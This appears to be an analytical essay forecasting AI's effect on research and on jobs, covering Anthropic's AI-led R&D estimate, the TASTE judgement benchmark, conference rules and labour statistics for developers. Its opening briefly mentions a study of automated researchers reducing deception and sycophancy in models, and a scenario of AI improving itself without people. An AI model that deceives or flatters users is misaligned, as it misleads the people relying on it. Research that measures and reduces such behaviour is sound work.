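AI can already do most of the steps in research where a benchmark measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured the results. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

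Campbell (2026) reported in the Engadget article *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic published a company-wide estimate on 17 September 2026. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It had its own models rate the work to produce the figure.

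That method is the main weakness, because whether Claude led a project or only helped with it is a matter of judgement, and a model's judgement can depend heavily on its instructions, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. The rise since February is more informative than the level, if Anthropic rated both months the same way. Anthropic also has reasons to like a high number, because it sells Claude and its chief executive wants the world to consider slowing AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor such figures.

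Anthropic's August risk report gives a more modest account, describing internal research as significantly faster because of AI but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is compatible with the 26 per cent figure. If Claude did that share of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The report is harder to reconcile with the fourfold gain in output that the median member of Anthropic's research staff estimated in March. Staff may have been estimating their individual output, much of which may never speed up the company's research.

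### Judging what is worth doing

Nearly all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026 were questions people had already asked, so solving them shows little about whether AI can choose good questions.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. For each question, four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident. A model had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at other kinds of work, scored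 close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The gap also depends on the kind of choice. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same question give too much weight to how well each one answers it. This may be easy to fix in training, and they think future models could close the gap.

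Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, and the test keeps only the clearest cases. If experts disagree this often, a funder will find it hard to tell whether a researcher has good judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

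*TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement about experiments more realistically. Its designers hired 24 people with relevant research experience, from organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours first. The participants then had to choose and interpret experiments without AI, but an AI model wrote all the code. The designers evidently think researchers can now delegate coding.

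The table gives a rough stage for each step in late 2026. The judgements in the last column are the least certain.

| Step | Mathematics and theoretical computer science | AI research | Laboratory and social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | tool | aid | tool |
| Finding an approach | aid or post-editor | post-editor where a benchmark exists | tool |
| Carrying it out | post-editor | post-editor | aid for code and analysis |
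| Checking | residual specialist | automatic where a benchmark exists, otherwise people | people |
| Explaining | aid or post-editor | aid | aid |

In translation and software, AI mostly arrived as a general assistant, and the worker's share of the work then shrank. In mathematics, checking, which is a post-editor's main task, was automated at almost the same time as drafting. A mathematician who now expects to make a living by verifying AI's proofs is therefore in a weaker position than a translator was in 2016. Simplifying and explaining those proofs is a more promising line of work.

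### What conferences now ask of authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has responded to AI by testing whether authors understand their papers. In a document on its 2027 rules, STOC explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it, and that authors who do this can't answer questions at a conference.

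The conference was also worried about the number of submissions. Each of the previous two editions received about 800. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665. If each paper gets three reviews, each of the committee's 99 members has about 50 to write, unless they pass some to outside reviewers. Submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR, whose papers mostly report experiments that no proof checker can verify, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

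STOC's new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but all authors must be human and must disclose substantive use. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work on camera. The video is supposed to be supplementary, but reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits.

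The video requirement resembles the rules that protect court interpreters, because both make a person necessary even when the machine's work is correct. It is weaker in practice, since an author can rehearse an AI-written explanation and nobody can ask questions during a recording. The committee calls the rules experiments and could drop them next year.

Other conferences have moved in the same direction. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-written text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) allows it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility. The computer vision conference CVPR has a new quota aimed at unknown authors, which limits each person to one paper on which no author has a qualifying earlier publication. The quota will affect outsiders but not beginners who have an established co-author.

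### What the buyer of research pays for

A translation client wants a text and has no reason to care whether anyone understood it while translating it. Universities and public funders also want results, but they pay for people who understand a subject and can teach it. The new minimum spanning tree algorithm would save almost no time on a real network. It is valuable because it settles a question and shows how, so it is worth much less if nobody can follow it.

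Credit works differently too. Hiring committees treat a hard theorem as evidence of its author's ability. When AI supplied the main ideas, the theorem is just as true but is much weaker evidence of that ability. Being first also counts for less when AI companies prove the same result at the same time. Aaronson describes Anthropic and OpenAI releasing proofs of the same conjecture, open since the 1970s, on the same day.

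Mathematicians disagree about what should replace theorems as a measure of merit. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians used to rely on difficulty to determine which results mattered, and must now decide this openly. He compares the change to the invention of alchemy, after which an appraiser could mark down the price of gold without being accused of cheating. He thinks a machine can't decide what matters to people, so that job remains however good the machine gets. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, argues similarly, and describes the opposing view that society should give its mathematics budget to whichever people or machines produce the most truth.

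Braverman's argument shows that human mathematics can keep its meaning, but not that anyone will pay for it at the present scale. He answers that it costs little, because the American academic research community in mathematics has only about 8,000 members, and that society needs mathematically trained people to keep control of machines. The low cost is a good reason to expect that funders won't make cuts soon. Neither point helps a chemist at a drug company, whose employer mostly wants the drug. If understanding protects researchers' jobs, it probably protects academic ones best.

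### Young mathematicians

Dora Woodruff's *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) reports a survey that she and two other graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had planned for their own department. The survey spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous responses from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70 per cent said that they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

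DeepTech also reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet over 60 per cent paid for it themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the top ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. These researchers have adopted AI because of competition rather than because they want it, much as translators accept post-editing because agencies demand it.

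The survey does not show that the field is dying, though the blogger Romero (2026) reads it that way in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. Worried people are more likely to answer and pass on a questionnaire about AI, and a fall from 90 to 80 per cent counts the same as a fall from 90 to 10. Translators were also pessimistic in the 1990s, and their profession grew. But a profession can shrink because newcomers stop coming, before anyone cuts jobs, and a survey of newcomers would show that early.

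Senior researchers have a different experience. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "for me personally, at this stage in my career," and has used it to prove and formalise new theorems. He already has a reputation. Graduate students traditionally build theirs on modest problems that a supervisor picks out, and AI learned to solve those problems first. Chinese translators similarly lost the cheap, ordinary texts on which they used to practise.

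A student can still solve such a problem for practice, but solving it won't get them a job. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, advises beginners to use AI to learn more mathematics and to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with it. This is good advice for learning, but whether it helps their careers depends on hiring committees finding a way to reward knowledge that doesn't result in theorems.

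### Research that speeds itself up

The largest difference between research and the early professions is that an AI system that does AI research can help design its successor, which Google's 2016 translation system did not do.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the work people still do. If, as before, AI does its share in no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90 per cent and 20 times as fast at 95. Going from 26 to 31 per cent would raise the speed only from 1.35 to 1.45 times the old pace. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

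Faster research should produce better models sooner, and better models can take on more of the research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures the company considers possible. Progress could stall because of limits on energy or chips, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely. People could keep setting the direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI could improve itself without people, and the pace would depend mainly on how fast computers can run experiments.

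The second and third futures differ mostly in who chooses the questions and judges the results. TASTE tested only a small part of that, choosing between research proposals, and models did worse than experienced researchers. If AI learns to choose questions and judge results well, the time that translators spent at each stage will be a poor guide to research and to every other profession that uses the same models. Forecasters can track both the share of research that AI leads and the speed of research. At Anthropic, the share rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, while the company said the speed had not yet doubled.

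## Where the comparison misleads

A forecast about developers can be wrong even if it is based on accurate facts about translators. Translators may be an unusual case, or people may be blaming AI for developer job losses caused by rising interest rates.

### Other professions as the guide

AI reached translation, transcription, illustration and customer support first because it suited the work, and people write about these fields largely because workers in them lost income. A forecast based on typists or radiologists is very different. The table applies the rate of change in five occupations to the 1,717,800 software developers working in the United States in 2025.

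| Occupation used as the guide | Change over ten years | Developers in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical transcriptionists (pace of 2010–25) | −42% | 1.00 million |
| Word processors and typists (projection for 2025–35) | −34% | 1.13 million |
| Translators and interpreters (pace of 2023–25) | −25% | 1.29 million |
| Accounting clerks (pace of 1980–2018) | −9% | 1.56 million |
| Radiologists (projection for 2024–34) | +3% | 1.77 million |

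The estimate depends on the figure chosen as well as the occupation. The official projection for translators is 2 per cent growth, and using it instead of their recent record would give 1.75 million developers.

The typists' figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*, which ranks typists first, with 40,400 jobs in 2025 and 26,500 expected in 2035. TechInformed attributes part of the decline to other workers taking over the typing. The same could happen to the simplest software work, since managers and shop owners now build small tools for themselves, but the typists' figure is a poor guide to the rest of a developer's job.

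Radiologists are the usual counterexample, and demand for them has stayed strong despite Hinton's forecast. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a free program from 2017 that could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Slashdot's summary of her article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, reports that regulators have cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, yet only 48 per cent of radiologists use AI. Average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, though Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* gives $571,000 for that year.

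These figures are less reassuring for developers than they look. Radiologists spend only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, so software that did all of it would let 64 people do the work of 100. Hospitals would need 56 per cent more scans to keep everyone busy. This hasn't happened yet, because half the profession doesn't use the software. Radiology shows that a profession can last for a decade after a good program appears, but not what happens once everyone relies on one.

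Accountants fall somewhere in between, depending on the work they do. Michael Handel, a sociologist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, points out in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022) that software may replace those who mainly prepare tax filings and leave others unaffected. The table uses accounting clerks because they have a long record. Their number fell by about a third over 38 years while their pay rose. But clerks and accountants are different occupations, and the computers that changed clerks' work were not AI.

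A fairer test would choose the occupations before knowing how they fared. Handel came close when he took the jobs that well-known writing on automation had called vulnerable and checked what happened to all of them. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a summary of his results, reports that 11 such occupations grew by 13.9 per cent on average between 2008 and 2018. Translators and interpreters were among the fastest growing. Someone who ran this test in 2018 would have concluded that translators were safe, a few years before their number began to fall.

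The early professions are still of some use as a guide, because much of software development shares the features that suited them to AI, and it also has tests. Selection is therefore a better reason to doubt the size of a forecast fall than to doubt that AI will affect developers at all.

### Four cases and several paths

The early professions followed different paths. Translation went through the stages roughly in order, but illustration mostly skipped the middle ones, and customer support was at two stages at once.

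The four-stage pattern fits nearly all of this, which is a weakness. If a profession may skip any of the four stages, the pattern allows 15 different histories. If different parts of a profession can also be at different stages, it allows far more. When a pattern can fit almost any outcome, its fit with the past is little evidence that it will fit the future.

Four cases are also a small sample, and they are not independent. If AI were as likely to raise demand for a profession's workers as to lower it, four independent professions would all lose work one time in 16, which would be fair evidence against even odds. If the four are worth only two independent cases, the chance is one in four, which is weaker evidence.

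To test the pattern properly, someone would have to use it to make written, dated predictions about a profession it wasn't based on, before the results are in. The predictions would need to be specific enough to turn out false, such as "Within three years of adopting full AI drafts, law firms will hire fewer junior researchers per case", rather than vague ones like "Legal research will pass through post-editing".

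The case for learning from these professions depends on more than how many there are. Terribile timed post-editors, and researchers have graded the errors in medical notes. Those measurements explain why a client drops a check or a doctor keeps one, and that explanation can be tested in another profession even if the sequence of stages is wrong.

### A lead that may have disappeared

Translation was a useful warning for software work because AI affected it years earlier. That gap existed largely because each field needed its own AI system, and one that could translate couldn't program.

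General models are now useful in many occupations at once. Tomlinson and colleagues scored how far Microsoft's chatbot applied to each kind of work over nine months of 2024. Media and communication workers, the group that includes translators, scored 0.38, information clerks 0.33, mathematical occupations 0.32 and computer occupations 0.29, while most manual trades scored below 0.1. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that some people use generative AI at work even in the least exposed fifth of European occupations.

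The time that each field spent between stages shows how much the pace has changed.

| Step | Translation | Software development | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| From suggestions to full drafts | about 20 years | just under 3 years | about 14 months |
| From full drafts to skipping the human check | up to 10 years | about 1 year, at one company | almost none, because proof checkers already existed |

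Translation agencies adopted post-editing around 2016, about nine years before software got its equivalent, the unattended agent, in May 2025. By 2026, clients were dropping human review of translations and at least one software company was dropping human review of code, so translation had almost no lead in this step.

The comparison is rough. The mathematics figure covers the period between one researcher's remark and one paper, and the software company had ordered its developers to double their output, which most companies have not done. The difference is still too large for the choice of dates to explain.

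Forecasters disagree about whether adoption will keep speeding up. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares AI with earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. Electricity took 14 years to get from its breakthrough to a first usable product, while computing and AI each took six. The next step, from that product to a mass standard, has stayed at about four years. For AI, this step runs from the release of GPT-2 in February 2019 to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-2 is a doubtful starting point because hardly anyone used it at work, and a later one would make AI look faster at this step.

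*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives arguments for both slow and fast adoption of AI. Electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades because factories and institutions had to change first, and companies adopting AI have to change too. People who expect faster adoption reply that capable AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own integration.

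If the slower view is right, translation could still give advance warning of how institutions respond, such as how courts treat machine output or what unit agencies pay by, even after it stops giving warning of what the technology can do. When the next major model comes out, a forecaster can check how far ahead the early professions still are. If time to edit, human code review and support escalations all shift within a few months, the early professions no longer change before software work does.

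### Interest rates, taxes and the hiring boom

Jobs exposed to AI began to do worse before ChatGPT existed. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly American records to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming unemployment benefit. People in exposed groups, such as computing, had usually been 20 to 80 per cent less likely to claim than people in groups such as construction. That advantage started shrinking in early 2022 and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023.

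The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When Frank and colleagues allowed jobs exposed to AI to respond differently to interest rates, they found no significant further effect after the release, but when they left interest rates out, ChatGPT appeared to have a large effect. Many studies of AI and jobs compare the periods before and after November 2022, so they may mistake the effect of interest rates for the effect of AI.

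Two other changes affected software in particular. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and job advertisements for developers peaked in early 2022, then fell sharply. From the 2022 tax year, American companies also had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. A firm that spent everything it earned on developers could therefore owe tax despite making no profit. Frank and colleagues offer the tax change only as a hypothesis and don't claim that any one cause was decisive.

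GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI tool that became public in June 2022, probably doesn't explain the timing, because unemployment risk also rose among office, legal and engineering workers, who had little use for code completion.

Frank and colleagues checked recent graduates separately, because people who have never had a job often can't claim unemployment benefits. In millions of LinkedIn profiles, they found that before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already taking fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had. The researchers also cite a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell at similar rates. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI replaces beginners first.

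This evidence is good on the start of the decline and weaker on what has happened since. The benefit records end in October 2025, five months after GitHub introduced its unattended agent, and the LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024. The broad groups also combine web developers with statisticians. In California and Washington, both centres of the technology industry, the risk in computing jobs did rise after ChatGPT's release. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which runs to mid-2026, still finds a gap for young workers after allowing for exposure to interest rates. Frank and colleagues note that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, which could mean the market is bad for graduates in general.

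Interest rates and AI probably both contributed to the decline in work for developers. Translation may therefore be a poor basis for a forecast, because the two declines may have different main causes. Freelance translators lost orders in 2016 and 2017 in the languages that Google's new system covered, which interest rates can't explain. Nobody has equally clean evidence for developers.

Someone could look for AI's effect on software jobs in the same way, by comparing kinds of software work that AI does well with kinds it does badly. Developers who work mainly in C and C++ still write much more of their code by hand than other developers do. If vacancies for them have fallen as fast as vacancies for web developers, then taxes, interest rates or the end of the hiring boom are more likely causes than AI. Offshoring needs a separate check, because a job that moves from Texas to Poland counts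 as a lost job in American figures. Worldwide counts like the one for call centres would still include that job.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that the American sectors that use the most AI also use the most cloud computing (a correlation of 0.92) and specialised software (0.90). With only 19 sectors, comparing industries can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of being a digital business.

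### What the figures count

Counting translators together with interpreters can hide most of a decline in translators. Suppose an occupation has 60 translators and 40 interpreters. If the number of translators falls by 20 per cent and the number of interpreters rises by 20 per cent, the total falls by only 4 per cent, from 100 to 96. A forecaster who sees only the total will badly underestimate the decline in translators.

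The same statistics can't show when a profession moves from one stage to another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes post-editing as an ordinary part of translators' work. A translator who used to write every sentence and now corrects drafts for half the pay rate still counts as one translator, and if she is self-employed, the wage figures don't include her lower income.

Job titles cause similar problems in other occupations. Handel notes that some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving lorries count three million American drivers, but only 1.7 million of them drive heavy lorries, and some of those drive cement mixers rather than long motorway routes. "Software developer" covers both people who maintain bank systems and people who make simple apps, and their prospects probably differ as much as those of translators and interpreters.

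Payroll data miss freelancers completely, so the official count probably understates the damage to translators. Buyers on freelance platforms can leave more easily than large clients, so platform figures probably overstate the damage to the whole profession. The true damage is likely to be somewhere between the two.

Measures of what AI can do also have gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* draw mostly on sources that leave out image and video generation, so they are a poor guide to illustration. The sources that estimate what AI could do assume abilities from mid-2023 or earlier, before coding agents. All the sources treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks or abilities. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top exposure category, but the Bureau expects the number of customer service representatives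 to fall by 5 per cent by 2035 and the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4 per cent.

Tomlinson and colleagues point out that people use ChatGPT more for writing and Claude more for coding and mathematics, so a ranking of occupations based on one company's usage data partly reflects who its customers are.

### Licences, liability and employers

AI's error rate does not explain why some fields adopt it faster. *The Institutional Window* (2026) collects studies that found security flaws in 27 to 39 per cent of AI-written code. In another test, two specialised legal research tools gave invented or false answers 17 and 33 per cent of the time. These are older tools, but their error rates were similar, and software companies still let AI do much more of the work than law firms did. A developer can often fix a bad change the same afternoon, while a lawyer who cites an invented case has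 to answer to a judge.

Fear of blame slows adoption even without a specific rule. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), one participant said judges might avoid AI tools because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" when they ran for office. Participants were more optimistic about AI in work where little could go wrong.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to measure how much risk limits automation. They divided 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and had four AI models score each activity from 0 to 3 for whether AI can do it and from 1 to 5 for how much harm a failure could cause. An activity that AI can fully do gets an automation score of 1 if the risk is low and 0.7 at risk level 3. The score can't exceed 0.3 at level 4, where a failure could lead to a lawsuit, and it is zero at level 5, where someone could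 die.

A task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity. If a lawyer's task consists of four pieces of drafting that score 1 and a final approval that scores 0.3, the task scores 0.3, whereas an average would give 0.86. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

Only 41 occupations score 0.6 or more, and just over half score below 0.3. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, followed by mathematicians at 0.69 and typists at 0.68. The Bureau expects the number of typists to fall by 34 per cent by 2035 and the number of data scientists to rise by 35 per cent, so employment could fall in one occupation and grow in another with nearly the same score. Gao and Huang acknowledge that they leave out demand, and they warn against reading the score as a forecast of unemployment.

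Gao and Huang also chose the caps themselves. Looser and stricter caps gave nearly the same ranking, but this doesn't test the input scores. Those came from small open models released in 2024, and Gao and Huang expect to have to redo them within 6 to 12 months. The method rates an activity without its setting, so writing code gets the same risk rating for a game as for an insulin pump. When 31 experts rated a sample of the activities, managers and lawyers rated the ambiguous cases about a third of a point riskier than the models did. That is some evidence that institutions resist automation more than a description of the work would suggest.

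A requirement for human approval can keep someone in the job without keeping the work accurate. *The Institutional Window* cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers assessed 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8 per cent when the AI had suggested the wrong answer. If human approval adds so little accuracy, courts and insurers may eventually stop requiring it. Texas has already weakened the protection that certification gave court reporters. Comparing reporters' pay there with pay in states whose rules have not changed would show how much such protection affects pay.

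Developers and most researchers need no licence, so liability protects them less than it protects doctors. Employment probably protects them more than it protected freelance translators. An employer has to decide to dismiss a developer, and may face a union, as the Commonwealth Bank did. The employer can also give the developer other work. These protections mostly delay losses for people who already have jobs, because a company needs no one's agreement to stop hiring.

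### A procedure for using the comparison

Forecasters can still use the early professions if they match them carefully and don't ask for too much precision.

1. Divide the profession into kinds of work. For each one, ask whether the buyer can judge the result without help, who answers for mistakes, whether the workers are freelancers or employees, and whether a lower price would bring in much more work. Then choose the past case with the most similar answers, even if it produces something quite different.
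2. Forecast the direction from those answers, and check that interest rates, taxes or offshoring would not produce the same change.
3. Forecast the order of events. Freelancers' rates tend to fall before their numbers do, and employers tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.
4. Treat the speed as very uncertain. A stage that lasted ten years in translation could last one year now, or longer than ten where the law requires a person.
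5. Estimate the size from at least three different professions, including one that did well, and keep the whole range.

In legal research, a junior lawyer finds the cases and a senior one signs the brief, much as a transcriptionist typed the note and a doctor signed it. When AI supplies the draft, the senior lawyer still has to check it, so the junior's work is more at risk. Because law firms employ their juniors, the first effect should be a fall in hiring. Liability may keep the human check in place for many years, but firms could cut junior hiring well before it disappears.

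If the forecaster's best guess is that firms will employ 10 per cent fewer juniors in ten years, the range should run from about −30 to +3 per cent. The Bureau has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three, so the range should include a fall of 30 per cent, and radiologists are a reason to include a small rise. The evidence does not support a narrower range, though this one may look too wide to be useful.

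Revisions to official projections give a rough minimum for how wide a forecast's range should be. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of software developers would grow by 15.8 per cent between 2024 and 2034. A year later it projected about 10 per cent for 2025 to 2035, and raised its projection for computer and information research scientists from 19.7 to nearly 22 per cent. A ten-year forecast with a margin of two or three points is too confident when the estimate for developers can move by almost six points in a single year.
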